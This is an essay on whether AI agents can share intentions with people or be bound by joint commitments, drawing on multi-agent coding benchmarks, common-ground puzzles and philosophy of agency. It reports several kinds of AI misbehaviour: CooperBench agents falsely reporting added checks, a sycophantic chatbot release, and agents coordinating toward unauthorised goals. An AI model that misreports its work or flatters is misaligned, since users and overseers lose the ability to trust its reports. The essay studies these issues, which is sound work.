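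In one failed task, the agents carefully agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. On Bratman's account, partners in a shared activity would intend their plans to fit together in both respects.

When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the pair's changes conflicted 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise. Early planning was associated with significantly fewer conflicts at seven of eight levels of difficulty, so the difference probably isn't only because planning is easier on easy tasks. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. Pairs that asked more questions had more conflicts, perhaps because agents asked questions when they were already in trouble.

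To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

- *Expectation* (42%). One agent had clearly described what it was doing, but the other carried on as if it weren't. In one case, both agents announced their changes, and one then wrote its code as if the other's changes wouldn't exist.
- *Commitment* (32%). An agent didn't do what it had said it would. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code.
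- *Communication* (26%). The agents didn't exchange the information they needed. One asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer.

The missing check shows why a false report can be worse than silence. The duty to tell in Levesque and colleagues' theory helps only if partners' reports are true. If Karim told Ruth that he had checked last year's records when he hadn't, she would stop worrying about them, and nobody would check them before the switch.

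When Khatua and colleagues say that an agent broke a commitment, they mean only that its actions didn't match what it had promised. They don't claim that the agent had a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. Their categories also involve some judgement, because an agent that ignores its partner's plan may have failed to understand it or may have lost track of the message among everything else in its context.

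Khatua and colleagues suggest that training could explain some of these failures. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, because users may try to mislead them. But an agent in CooperBench can't see its partner's code, so it has to rely on such claims. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

A few successful pairs behaved much more like partners, although nobody had told them how. Some divided the work, with both agents confirming who would do what. Others reserved particular lines of code for each agent. In some negotiations, one agent offered two complete plans for what both would do, and the other picked one. These arrangements made it easier for each agent to rely on the other without seeing its code.

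But even AI agents that coordinated well with each other wouldn't necessarily be good partners for people, because skill at coordinating doesn't by itself make a system share people's goals. A group of agents could divide up the work and keep every promise to each other while pursuing something nobody had authorised.

Khatua and colleagues think that working with people takes the same basic abilities as working with other agents. That may be right, but a person can also make up for an AI partner's weaknesses by repeating a question or checking the work. We need experiments that pair people with AI systems to see whether people do this.

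### Building common ground with a chatbot

Poelitz and colleagues adapted a puzzle that psychologists had used to study how pairs of people build common ground. One partner, the Helper, can see a target pattern made of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many of them similar, but can't see the target. They have to agree by text message on which pieces to use and where to put them.

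Each of the 40 participants did a practice puzzle and then four more with GPT-4.1, a model released in 2025. Half were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message after making a move. In the other half, the Helper relied on words alone. Every puzzle used the same four pieces in a different arrangement, so a pair could save effort by agreeing on names for them.

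When two people do tasks like this, their descriptions usually get shorter. "The pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" might become "the checkerboard". Pairs who can't see the same things tend to talk more, because they have to ask about and correct things they would otherwise notice.

Some of the same effects appeared with GPT-4.1. Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the board. With this shared view, human Helpers used fewer words as they went on, and Workers asked for clarification less often.

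The pairs didn't get more accurate with practice. GPT-4.1 kept giving long descriptions of pieces even when a short one would have been clear, and the partners had few phrases in common, and fewer over time. Pairs without a shared view asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer corrections than pairs with one, even though they had more need to check their understanding.

The messages suggest why. In one case, a human Worker without a shared view asked whether the last move was right. GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next piece. Two people in this position could have established what was on the board by having the Worker describe it. In another, a human Helper asked GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece and had to ask for the same rotation again in the next puzzle. Similarly, Ruth couldn't treat the two date formats as common ground if she had to mention them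 every time her AI agent started a new table.

When the partners did come to use the same terms, it was mostly because people adapted to the model. GPT-4.1 referred to the pieces by identification number because the code that moved them required it. Some human Helpers began to use these numbers too, and a few asked the model for a list. The numbers made their messages shorter and less ambiguous, but the Helpers had to remember them or look them up. People make similar concessions to a colleague who only understands technical terms, so this could count as building common ground, though the effort was very one-sided.

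People may also have made less effort because they knew they were talking to a machine. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. Their own experiment can't separate this effect from the model's limitations, because it didn't include pairs of people solving the same puzzles by text. They compared their results with older research instead, much of it on people who talked aloud.

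The experiment had only ten people for each combination of role and view, so it could also easily have missed a modest improvement with practice. Poelitz and colleagues expect later models to behave differently. Their benchmark would be especially useful for testing whether a newer model remembers corrections and helps its partner work out what went wrong.

### An agent that kept notes on its partner

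*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it helps for an AI agent to work out what its human partner is thinking. A person and an agent made burgers together against the clock in a simulated kitchen. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model that is now well out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The agent sometimes had an extra component, which Zhang and colleagues called its theory of mind module. At regular intervals, the language model reviewed the game and wrote a short description of the person's habits, with advice on how to adapt to them. It might note that the person usually started with the most urgent order and prepared the bread first. The agent then used these notes to choose its actions and messages.

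The results come from 68 people, who each played three games with the module on and three with it off. Zhang and colleagues also split them into four groups according to who could send messages: both partners, only the person, only the agent, or neither.

The module made no significant difference to people's best scores, but people felt that the agent understood them better when the module was on, by a small but statistically significant margin. Nobody had told them which agent had the module, so they weren't just repeating what they had heard about it.

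The module had seemed more useful when Zhang and colleagues tested it with another program as the partner. Over ten games with each version, the average score was 136 with the module and 116 without it. Perhaps people adapted to the agent even when it didn't adapt to them, which left the module less to improve, but the experiment doesn't show this.

Teams did worst when both partners could send messages. Their average best score was about 164, compared with nearly 180 in the group without messages. This result reflects the setup of this cooking game more than the effect of communication in general. People controlled their cook with the keyboard and had to use the mouse to choose from 11 prepared messages while orders kept coming in. Most sent fewer than one message per game. They could also see everything the agent did, and they said they paid more attention to its actions than to its messages.

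Their reasons for feeling understood were similar. Most participants thought the agent understood them when its actions complemented theirs and it didn't repeat work they were already doing. This is a sensible way to judge a cook, but an agent could give the same impression by following a good rule for choosing its next job, without modeling its partner's beliefs.

### Feeling like a team

Psychologists also study the *sense of joint agency*, the feeling of control people have when they bring something about with others. For example, a pianist playing a duet may feel that *we* are producing the music, not just that she is producing half of it.

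In 2024, Uma Navare and colleagues tested whether people feel a sense of joint agency when they act with iCub, a humanoid robot. They presented the robot either as an agent with intentions or as a mechanical artifact. In the behavioural results, people showed a sense of joint agency only when they took the robot to have intentions.

Navare and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. When the robot seemed to have intentions, participants appeared to predict the sensory effects of its actions about as accurately as those of their own, and their brains processed both in a similar way. This suggests that their beliefs about the robot changed how they experienced acting with it, not just how they described it afterwards.

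This result isn't evidence that iCub had intentions, since Navare and colleagues changed how people saw the robot. It also means a company could make people feel more like partners of its product by describing the product differently, without improving how it cooperates.

The two questionnaires by Attig and colleagues, on cooperativeness and on feeling like a team, measure such impressions more directly. In one of their studies, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on their partner's hints. Each student played with another person and with two programs. One program followed rules based on how people play. The other had learned by trial and error from games with the first, so it had habits that people found hard to interpret.

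On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated their human partners 4.1 on average for cooperativeness, the rule-based program 3.7, and the program that had learned from the rule-based one 2.4. The average ratings for feeling like a team were 4.5, 4.3 and 3.3, and the difference between the human partners and the rule-based program was not statistically significant.

The students learned what kind of partner they had after playing but before filling in the questionnaire. So they knew the rule-based program was a program when they rated their feeling of being a team with it almost as high as with a person. What they believed during the game, before they were told, might still have influenced their ratings.

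The students also rated their own contribution and support in the team questionnaire, and these ratings hardly varied with the partner: 4.5 with a person, 4.7 with the rule-based program and 4.6 with the other program. Attig and colleagues suggest that people may tend to think well of themselves as partners whoever they work with. Another possible explanation is that Hanabi leaves players little choice about whether to cooperate.

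In another study, 133 electric car drivers rated a trip planner that recommends routes and charging stops. Attig and colleagues used only the questionnaire about cooperativeness, because they thought the planner had too little agency for anyone to feel they were on a team with it. The answers were still reliable, so people can consistently judge how cooperative a system seems even when they would not see it as a teammate.

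None of these studies lasted long enough to show how such feelings change when people work with the same system for months. Attig and colleagues also say researchers still need to test whether higher ratings go with better results or fewer errors.

### Task success, shared information and the feeling of partnership

CooperBench measures whether partners succeed at a task. Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle also measures whether they come to share information, and the questionnaires measure whether a person feels part of a team. Partners can easily do well on one of these measures and not on another. In the kitchen study, people felt better understood by an agent that didn't help them score more points.

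Two partners can succeed without sharing an intention. If two programmers edit different parts of the code, and each part works by itself, the merged code will pass its tests even if neither knew the other existed. Partners can also know each other's intentions without sharing one, as Ayesha and Ahmed did when they tilted the same table towards different targets. And someone can mistakenly feel like a partner, like the man who thinks he is helping a runner push her car when she is only stretching.

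Getting all three at once would be better evidence of a shared intention, but it wouldn't show what the partners would do if circumstances changed. Suppose Ruth's AI agent finishes the migration, keeps her informed and makes her feel that they did it together. It may have done so only because its instructions covered everything that happened. Bratman's partners would also be disposed to adjust their plans to each other, help each other and keep going when circumstances change.

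Researchers could test for some of this by changing the circumstances halfway through a task. For example, they could make the copying take three weeks instead of three days, in a way only the agent could notice, and give it no rule about delays. They could then see whether it tells Ruth, and whether it takes on some of her work so that she can still switch databases on time. An agent that did this reliably across many kinds of surprises would behave much more like Karim than one that only completed its half of the job. We would still have to decide whether this behavior is enough to count as having an intention.

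## Does an AI system have intentions that could be shared?

Ruth's AI agent might handle every surprise as well as Karim would and still have no intention of moving the database. Lacking that intention would rule it out as a partner on most accounts of shared intention. Bratman builds shared intention from each participant's own intentions, and Searle requires each participant to have a we-intention. Gilbert doesn't require matching personal intentions, but the parties must still express readiness to be committed, and it is hard to see how something without any intentions could do that.

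### What an intention has to do

In his example of the trip to Boston, Bratman identified an intention by its role in someone's planning. If Karim intends to copy the records at night, he has settled when to copy them and won't reopen the question without a reason. His other plans have to be consistent with this one, so he can't also plan to shut down the old database every evening. He also has to work out the means, such as getting permission to run scripts after hours. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows Bratman, takes the definition "choice with commitment" from Cohen and Levesque, and adds that agents track whether their attempts succeed.

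Whether anything in an AI system plays this role depends on the system. A language model takes in a text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. After training, it normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless somebody puts it back into the text. An AI agent adds software that runs the model repeatedly, and many agents keep a written plan, which the model rereads as it works. Let's say the plan in Ruth's case has four lines: copy the tables at night, run the checks, report to Ruth, switch the applications.

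If Ruth asks a language model in ten separate conversations whether to copy by day or by night, it may answer "night" seven times and "day" three times. It hasn't settled the question across those conversations, though within each one its answer becomes part of the text and influences what it writes next. The agent does better because its file preserves the decision. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) stresses this part of Bratman's theory. Without some way to store the results of deliberation, a plan made on Monday would have no connection with what is done on Thursday. But recording a decision doesn't guarantee acting on it, as when people write "learn Italian" on a list and then do nothing about it. The line about copying at night settles the matter only if it controls what the agent does that night. We can't take this for granted,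 since some of the programming agents in CooperBench promised to add a check and then didn't.

Suppose a colleague messages the agent, "Wouldn't mornings be better?" and gives no reason. If the agent immediately rewrites its plan, it wasn't very committed to it. Systems built on language models can give way too easily. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, mention a version of ChatGPT that its makers withdrew because a change meant to make it more agreeable had made it sycophantic. An agent that never reconsidered would also be a bad partner. If the colleague writes that the analyst's reports now run all night, the agent should reconsider its plan. Bratman's theory requires the agent to treat these two messages differently, which would be easy to test.

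Fitting plans together is harder. The analyst might ask the same agent to run her reports at night, which would slow the copying. If both jobs are in one file, the model reads them together and may detect the conflict, but nothing guarantees that it will. A system could represent each goal well and still pursue goals that defeat one another. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that engineers who want to build AI agents must give them capacities directed at consistency and unity of purpose, and that existing accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this.

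AI agents most clearly meet the condition about means. Chai and Railton describe an agent that, when asked to buy a cinema ticket, might look up the showings, read reviews and consider which films the person has liked before, without further prompting. Ruth's agent similarly works out that it needs access to both databases and a script that converts the dates. A language model by itself can list these steps but can't carry them out.

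In January 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* judged that language models might coordinate briefly within a session but probably lacked sustained, hierarchical intentions. A philosophy professor has such intentions when she means to teach her students and, as part of that, to explain an objection to utilitarianism. The agent's plan to move the database is also hierarchical, because it includes copying the tables, which includes converting the dates.

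Keeping the structure in a file rather than in the agent does not rule out an intention. Suppose an injury makes Karim forget each day's decisions overnight, so he writes them in a notebook and follows it every morning. We would still say that he intends to finish the migration. But Karim would be puzzled to find an instruction in his own notebook to delete every customer whose name begins with B. If the agent would carry out any line that anybody added to its file, it is following instructions, and the file is not much like a memory of what it decided.

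### Looking inside the model

A system could pass all these tests through a collection of unrelated habits. Researchers would have better evidence of an intention if they could find a state inside the system that caused it to pass them.

The philosopher Iwan Williams looks for one in *Intention-like representations in language models?* He takes five properties from the philosophical literature, and explains them in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*:

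- *Directive function.* A belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to match the fridge. An intention to put beer there is supposed to change it.
- *Distality.* People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- *Abstraction.* A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to find a well-paid job leaves almost everything open.
- *Commitment.* An intention selects one course of action from several that someone may find tempting, and it resists reconsideration.
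- *Planning.* An intention calls for means and rules out incompatible plans.

Williams compares two kinds of internal representation with this list. One is the function vector. If you give a language model the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by "up", it will probably continue with "down". Researchers have found patterns of activity that represent the task, here giving a word's opposite. If they add the pattern while the model processes a new word, the model tends to give that word's opposite, even without examples.

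A function vector seems to be directive, because it makes the model do something rather than recording a fact. It is also abstract, since it works for many words. Commitment is much harder to see in it, because nothing about the vector makes the model weigh a reason for changing tasks or notice that two tasks conflict. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, Williams finds that language models have representations that are like intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. He also doubts that the question has a clear yes or no answer, because a state may have some of the five properties and lack others.

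There is more direct evidence that models plan ahead. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) claimed only that some implicit planning was probable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, it had an active representation of "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

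The representation of "rabbit" meets some of Bratman's conditions for an intention. It comes before the action, it influences which words the model chooses on the way to the rhyme, and changing it changes the result. But it covers only one line ahead, and the experiment doesn't show that the model would keep its planned rhyme when given a bad reason to choose another.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also from Anthropic in 2025, tests whether models can report on states like this. The researchers added the representation of a known concept to a model's internal activity and measured how this changed the model's reports about itself. Models sometimes noticed the added concept and identified it correctly. In a related test, the researchers put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models tended to call the word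 an accident, but they were more likely to say they had meant it if the researchers had also added the matching concept to their earlier activity. Their answers therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state and not only on the text, though their ability to report on such states was unreliable.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Sarti, Arghal and colleagues studied an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid with walls. The agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones on grids with different sizes and numbers of obstacles. They report that the agent did worse on harder grids and that irrelevant things that looked like goals affected its behaviour. But it did about equally well when they changed a grid without making it harder, and it could handle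 goals that it had to reach on the way to another.

Sarti and colleagues also trained a separate program, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe classified each cell as empty, a wall, the agent, the goal or outside the grid. A small neural network probe was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 39% for a simpler, linear one. They found that the model represented its own position and the goal's coarsely but consistently, so the agent had some internal record of where it was trying to go. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and a further test is needed to show that the agent relies on it.

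*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that using such findings to match an internal state to a list of what beliefs, desires or intentions do is typically an unreliable way to label it, unless there is also evidence from behaviour. A state that acts like an intention in a laboratory task may play another role elsewhere. For example, the representation of "rabbit" guides a couplet, but it would be rash to conclude that a representation of "night" guides the copying of Ruth's tables in the same way.

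### Is a pattern of behaviour enough?

Some philosophers think that behaviour alone can settle the question. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) distinguishes deep and shallow theories of beliefs and desires. On a deep theory, beliefs and desires are internal states that represent things and cause behaviour. On a shallow theory, having them means being disposed to respond in the right ways across many situations, regardless of what happens internally. Shallow theories are also called interpretationism, because they hold that someone has a belief if we can correctly interpret them as having it.

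The best-known shallow theory is Daniel Dennett's. Someone playing against a chess computer can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to protect its queen and knows that a bishop is threatening it. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. The player can't feasibly calculate what the computer's circuits will do, and knowing that its makers designed it to play chess doesn't help much in predicting the move. On Dennett's view, if the stance reliably gives us a lot of predictive power that we couldn't feasibly get in another way, the system really does have those beliefs and desires.

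This doesn't make minds a matter of opinion, since the patterns are there whether or not anyone notices them. Dennett also tells us to attribute only the mental states we need to make the predictions. A thermostat may in a thin sense "want" to keep something at a certain level, but it can't tell a room from a boiler, so we shouldn't credit it with beliefs about rooms.

Ruth often takes the intentional stance towards her agent. If one of its scripts fails, she expects it to try another way of copying the table, although she has no idea what commands it will use. Predictions like this would justify attributing a goal. To attribute an *intention*, an interpreter needs a pattern that a mere desire wouldn't explain. The agent's responses to the colleague's two messages could provide one. If the agent only preferred copying at night, a vague suggestion might easily change when it copies. If it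 sticks to its plan until someone gives it a reason to change, we predict its behavior better by treating the question of when to copy as settled. Interpretationism also builds in the consistency that worried Shea, who notes that Dennett's view requires some coherence among a system's goals.

It isn't yet clear how well current systems fit such patterns. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines language models' internal representations and their dispositions to act, and finds the evidence on dispositions inconclusive.

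Frankish adopts Dennett's approach because he wants to give language models the benefit of the doubt, but he doesn't grant them much. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan named Sally who wants to see where he was married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, a standard by which it has millions of beliefs.

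But Frankish thinks the model has only one basic desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply in a way that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Attributing this desire is enough to predict everything the model does, so Dennett's rule against extra attributions excludes any others. If Frankish is right, a chatbot that helps Ruth plan her migration intends only to give a good reply, and doesn't intend that the records get moved.

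His argument is much weaker for an AI agent, for a reason he gives himself. He explains that we attribute more desires to people because what they say is part of a huge web of other behaviour. An agent that copies tables, checks them and tries again at three in the morning, when nobody is reading its messages, shows some of that other behaviour, which the chat game doesn't predict. One could reply that the agent is playing a "task game", in which it wants only to do whatever counts as completing the job. That makes the same predictions as an intention to move the records, except when the agent could satisfy the wording of the job without achieving its purpose. The three-week delay is such a case, since only an agent trying to give Ruth a working database this week would have a reason to tell her about it.

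### Borrowed goals

Even if an AI agent has a goal, the goal seems to belong to someone else. Chai and Railton agree that people mostly set the goals of today's AI agents. For example, a passenger gives a self-driving car its destination, and the car chooses only how to get there. But Chai and Railton don't think agency requires someone else to set the goals, since agents in nature form and change their final goals as well as their plans.

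People take on goals from others too. Karim had no interest in the old database until his manager assigned him the migration, but he does intend to complete it. Chai and Railton point out that people acquire most of their goals through social learning, and Bratman even allows that someone can share an intention under coercion. So where a goal came from doesn't determine whether someone intends to achieve it.

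A stronger objection is that the agent may have nothing of its own to judge the assignment by. Karim took on the migration because it served other things he wanted, such as keeping his job, and he could have refused it for the same sort of reason. Some AI systems do refuse requests, but their makers trained them to. If that disqualified their standards, it would also disqualify Karim's, which came from genes and an upbringing he didn't choose. Karim can still bring more to the decision. He can weigh the migration against his health, his friendships and his plans for next year, whereas the agent may have only its instructions and some general habits from training. This makes the agent a much less independent partner. But Bratman's test is whether the agent's goal settles questions and guides its plans, and a goal can do that even if the agent has few other concerns to weigh against it.

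### A system that cares about nothing

Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they know a lot and want almost nothing. He argues that human desires come from our needs as social creatures that have to survive and reproduce. A language model has no needs, so it gains nothing by informing or warning anyone.

Yet he also credits a chess computer with a desire to play chess, though it doesn't need to play. On his shallow view, then, a system can have a desire that serves no need. Intending also differs from wanting. The *Primer* gives the example of people who intend to exercise although they don't want to. Such people usually want something else, like better health, so an opponent could say that intentions must ultimately serve something that matters to the agent. The opponent would then have to explain what "mattering" adds to a stable goal that organises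 everything else the system does.

One natural view is that intending requires feeling, and therefore consciousness. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) mentions consciousness among the things intending might require, along with theory of mind, self-representation and intrinsic goals. It leaves the question open but warns against holding language models to a higher standard than we apply to children.

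Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, which don't include consciousness and which each come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They see little reason to think that present AI agents have phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to see something or be in pain. Access consciousness, which means representing one's own mental states and using them to guide action, may begin when a system builds a model of itself. They leave open whether a system would need consciousness and emotion to solve problems as generally as people do.

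Chai and Railton deny that chatbots have genuine personalities, because chatbots lack consciousness, affect and a unified self. On their view, a chatbot's "supportiveness" is only a shallow simulation. So when Ruth's agent helps her find the fault in her script, they could accept that it is pursuing a goal but deny that it is being kind. Bratman's account of shared agency doesn't require partners to be kind.

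### Do the agent's words express an intention?

Ruth and Karim came to share an intention partly by talking, and the agent talks as well. When it posts, "I think we should hold off on the switch", it appears to be making a proposal. But according to an influential theory by the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker means something by a sentence only if they intend the hearer to respond in some way, to recognise that intention, and to respond partly because of that recognition.

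Bonard's *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* illustrates the theory with a murder case. Ludo wants a detective to suspect Merel. If he secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief near the body, the detective may suspect her, but Ludo hasn't communicated anything to the detective, because he is hiding his intention. If he looks the detective in the eye and theatrically drops the handkerchief, which they both know is Merel's, he has communicated something to the detective without speaking.

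The objection is that language models have no such intentions, so their words aren't really proposals, promises or warnings. Frankish accepts this and concludes that they don't assert or advise, but Bonard does not accept it. He agrees that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could not communicate in this sense, because its 200 lines of code matched keywords such as "mother" to ready-made replies. But nobody can read through a modern neural network the way they can read ELIZA's code. Everyday impressions are also unreliable, since some people readily see minds in machines, while others refuse to see them whatever the machine does.

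Bonard therefore proposes to work out which mental capacities are sufficient for human communication, find experiments that test for them, and run them on an AI system. If the system performed as people do, this would be evidence that it can genuinely communicate. In one of his examples, someone asks whether Joe brought beer to the party and is told that Joe forgot his wallet. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly inferred that Joe probably hadn't brought any, though Bonard warns that this may have been luck.

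We could test what Ruth's agent does when she misunderstands a message. Suppose it reports the corrupt records, and her reply shows that she has misread the report. A speaker who intended her to understand would try again. GPT-4.1 did badly on a similar task in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, though newer systems may do better.

Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that the objection also depends on an ambiguity between Grice's nested intentions and ordinary goals. A system that lacked nested intentions might still have goals. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without intending anyone to recognise her intention. Leighton thinks that language models have no intentions of either kind but can still take part in language. Williams and Tim Bayne suggest a middle position, based on how children learn to assert things, and call chatbots "proto-assertors".

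Leighton's distinction is useful for thinking about shared agency. Even if the agent's messages lack Gricean intentions, the agent might still intend to move the records, just as a person might work on a project without mentioning it. However, Bratman's account also requires partners' intentions to be largely out in the open. Ruth could get some of that openness by reading the agent's plan and checking whether the agent follows it. But if its message about the switch isn't a proposal, she can't treat her "yes" as settling anything between them.

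### Who would the partner be?

We have not yet said what "the agent" is. It could be the trained model, the particular conversation or run in which the model is working for Ruth, or the character it presents, such as a helpful assistant with a name. Frankish raises a similar question in a footnote. He rejects the model in the abstract, because an abstract thing can't cause anything. He assumes he is talking about a physical copy of the model on a server, but allows that the agent might be something shorter-lived that exists only during one chat session.

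Bratman's conditions help to choose between these candidates. The trained model is a poor candidate. It may be working for thousands of people at once, helping Ruth copy records at night while it helps the analyst run the reports that slow the copying. If one agent were doing all this, its plans would conflict constantly and it would do nothing to reconcile them.

A single conversation has a more coherent set of goals, but it may be too short to count as the partner. The migration might take many sessions, and it would be odd to say that each session brings in a new partner.

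The character lasts longer and might even survive a change of model. But its intentions could be like Hamlet's, which we can discuss at length even though the actor playing him doesn't intend to kill anyone. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the actor kills no one, while the "assistant" really does move the records. Still, the same character appears in the analyst's conversations with different plans, so something besides personality must distinguish Ruth's partner from the analyst's.

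The best candidate seems to be the whole process of working on Ruth's job, which includes the model, the software that runs it and the file that carries the plan between sessions. It is the only candidate that keeps a single set of plans throughout the migration. Its boundaries are vague, as Chai and Railton would expect. They point out that the agent driving an autonomous car is partly a program in the cloud, that some systems use several agents within one process, and that companies continually update or replace them.

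An AI system can be an agent even if its boundaries are vague. Chai and Railton compare AI agents with corporations, which outlive their members and pursue goals without a unified mind. If the agent's maker installs a new model halfway through the migration, and the new model reads the file and carries on, we can say that the same process is still pursuing the same goal. We could also say that a replacement has taken over using the old partner's notes, as a colleague might if Karim left. Bratman's conditions don't settle which description is right, because the plan guides the migration either way.

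They are enough to settle a simpler case. Suppose Ruth opens a new conversation with the same model, where it has no access to the file, and asks how the migration is going. The same character answers her in the same friendly tone, but nothing in that conversation intends to move her records.

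## Can an AI system be bound by a joint commitment?

Ruth may have no claim on her AI agent, even if it intends to move her records. On Gilbert's account, she would have a claim on Karim because the two of them would have a joint commitment. Both would have openly expressed their readiness to enter it, neither could cancel it alone, and each could rebuke the other for breaking it.

Gina and Harry needed only a few words to commit themselves to going to the library. If Ruth asks her agent, "Shall we move the database this week?", it will very likely answer "Sure" as well.

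### What would make "Sure" binding?

The word alone can't be enough, because a ticket machine that displays "See you tomorrow" hasn't promised to be there. But we can't dismiss the agent's answer just because it may not intend what it says. On Gilbert's view, Marta and José are committed to walking to the bank even though each secretly plans to keep them from getting there. The agent does need to be ready to be committed, which seems to require some grasp of what a commitment is. For example, it would have to understand that it should carry on with the migration even if something more attractive comes up.

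In *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, Michael and Salice (2016) discuss the objection "But robots can't commit!" Commitments are supposed to hold against temptation, but a robot always takes the option its program ranks highest. Engineers could make keeping its commitments rank highest, but then the robot would seem to keep them because of its program, not because it had committed itself.

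Michael and Salice leave this objection unanswered, but its second half would also apply to people. Karim's parents brought him up to keep his word, and he can still stay late on Friday because he told Ruth he would. A better question is whether an agreement changes what the agent does. We could test this as Gräfenhain and her colleagues tested three-year-olds. One copy of the agent agrees with Ruth to do the migration, and another starts the migration without an agreement because it sees that the job needs doing. The analyst then offers each copy a more urgent task. If only the first checks with Ruth before leaving, the agreement has had some effect.

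Passing the test would remove one reason for saying that the agent couldn't owe Ruth anything. It wouldn't prove that the agent did, since a programmer could produce the same result with a single rule about agreements.

### Forgetting, and being replaced

Suppose the agent says "Sure" on Monday but has no record of it when Ruth opens a new session on Thursday. Forgetting doesn't release people from their commitments. If Karim forgets that he agreed to stay late, he still ought to stay, and Ruth can remind him. She can remind an agent in much the same way if it stores its agreements in a file. Memory loss is therefore a practical problem that engineers can largely solve.

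Michael and Salice also suggest giving robots a way to manage their reputations, which some fish can do. People would then have a reason to count on a robot that had reliably done its part. But a reputation needs an owner that lasts, and the process that moves Ruth's records ends when the job does. A broken promise would therefore mainly harm the reputation of the product and the company that sells it.

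That company can also replace the model on Wednesday without asking Ruth. This needn't break the rule that nobody may withdraw alone, because the company isn't a party to the agreement between Ruth and the agent. Replacing the model makes the agent unable to keep the commitment rather than cancelling it. Gilbert observes that people who can't go on usually say so without asking for their partner's agreement, and that their partners accept this. Ruth would accept it from Karim if he fell ill or his manager moved him to another project.

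The comparison fails in one respect. Karim's manager can take him off the migration but can't change his view of what he owes Ruth, whereas a developer can retrain an agent so that it no longer gives any weight to agreements. If someone else can do that overnight, the agent's word gives Ruth very little assurance, even if the agent was sincere on Monday.

The company could be party to a joint commitment, but it never agreed to move this database with Ruth. Companies do make commitments, and Gilbert allows that people can be jointly committed without knowing each other personally. The company will also still exist on Thursday, and it can answer a complaint and pay for a mistake. It may have promised Ruth's employer a working service, but probably nobody there has heard of the migration. If the service fails, Ruth can complain about that, but she can't accuse the company of abandoning something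 they were doing together.

### Rebukes that cost nothing

When Ruth writes, "You told me you'd checked these tables," the agent may apologise, but the rebuke doesn't hurt it. Gilbert's account doesn't require a rebuke to hurt. Even if Karim never minded criticism, Ruth would still be in a position to criticise him.

Guilt matters more for reliability. People often keep commitments because they expect to feel guilty if they don't. Michael and Salice propose giving robots states that play the role of guilt without being real emotions. For instance, Ruth's agent could give a lower score to any plan that breaks an agreement. This might make it as dependable as Karim, though it wouldn't show that the agent could take her rebuke to heart.

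Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, argues that even robots without feelings can have duties and claims in joint action. He asks us to imagine Anita, who behaves like anyone else but has no conscious experience. If Arnold cheats her at chess, she still seems entitled to object, and Löhr thinks the same holds if Anita is a robot. Criticism can correct a partner's behaviour and praise can encourage it, including when the partner is a robot that responds to them. Criticism also presupposes that the partner did something wrong. Löhr concludes that if it is appropriate to criticise the robot, it is appropriate to say that the robot had a duty.

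Löhr's argument rests on the assumption that the correct use of words like "entitled" depends mainly on what they do for us in conversation. He calls this "not implausible" and doesn't try to prove it. One problem is that a statement can have its intended effect without being true. A father might get his daughter to tidy her room by saying "You promised" when she hadn't. Löhr could answer that he means the function of the whole practice, which would collapse if people lied like this all the time. Even so, our practice of criticising machines could be useful and still be mistaken.

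Löhr limits this argument to robots that can judge whether a criticism is justified and, above all, can say no. If Arnold keeps buying the wrong wood for the house he and the robot are building, the robot must be able to refuse to go on.

### A partner that has to stop

Ruth's agent has to stop whenever she tells it to. It can warn her that half the customers are in each database, but if she insists, it can't hold her to the migration.

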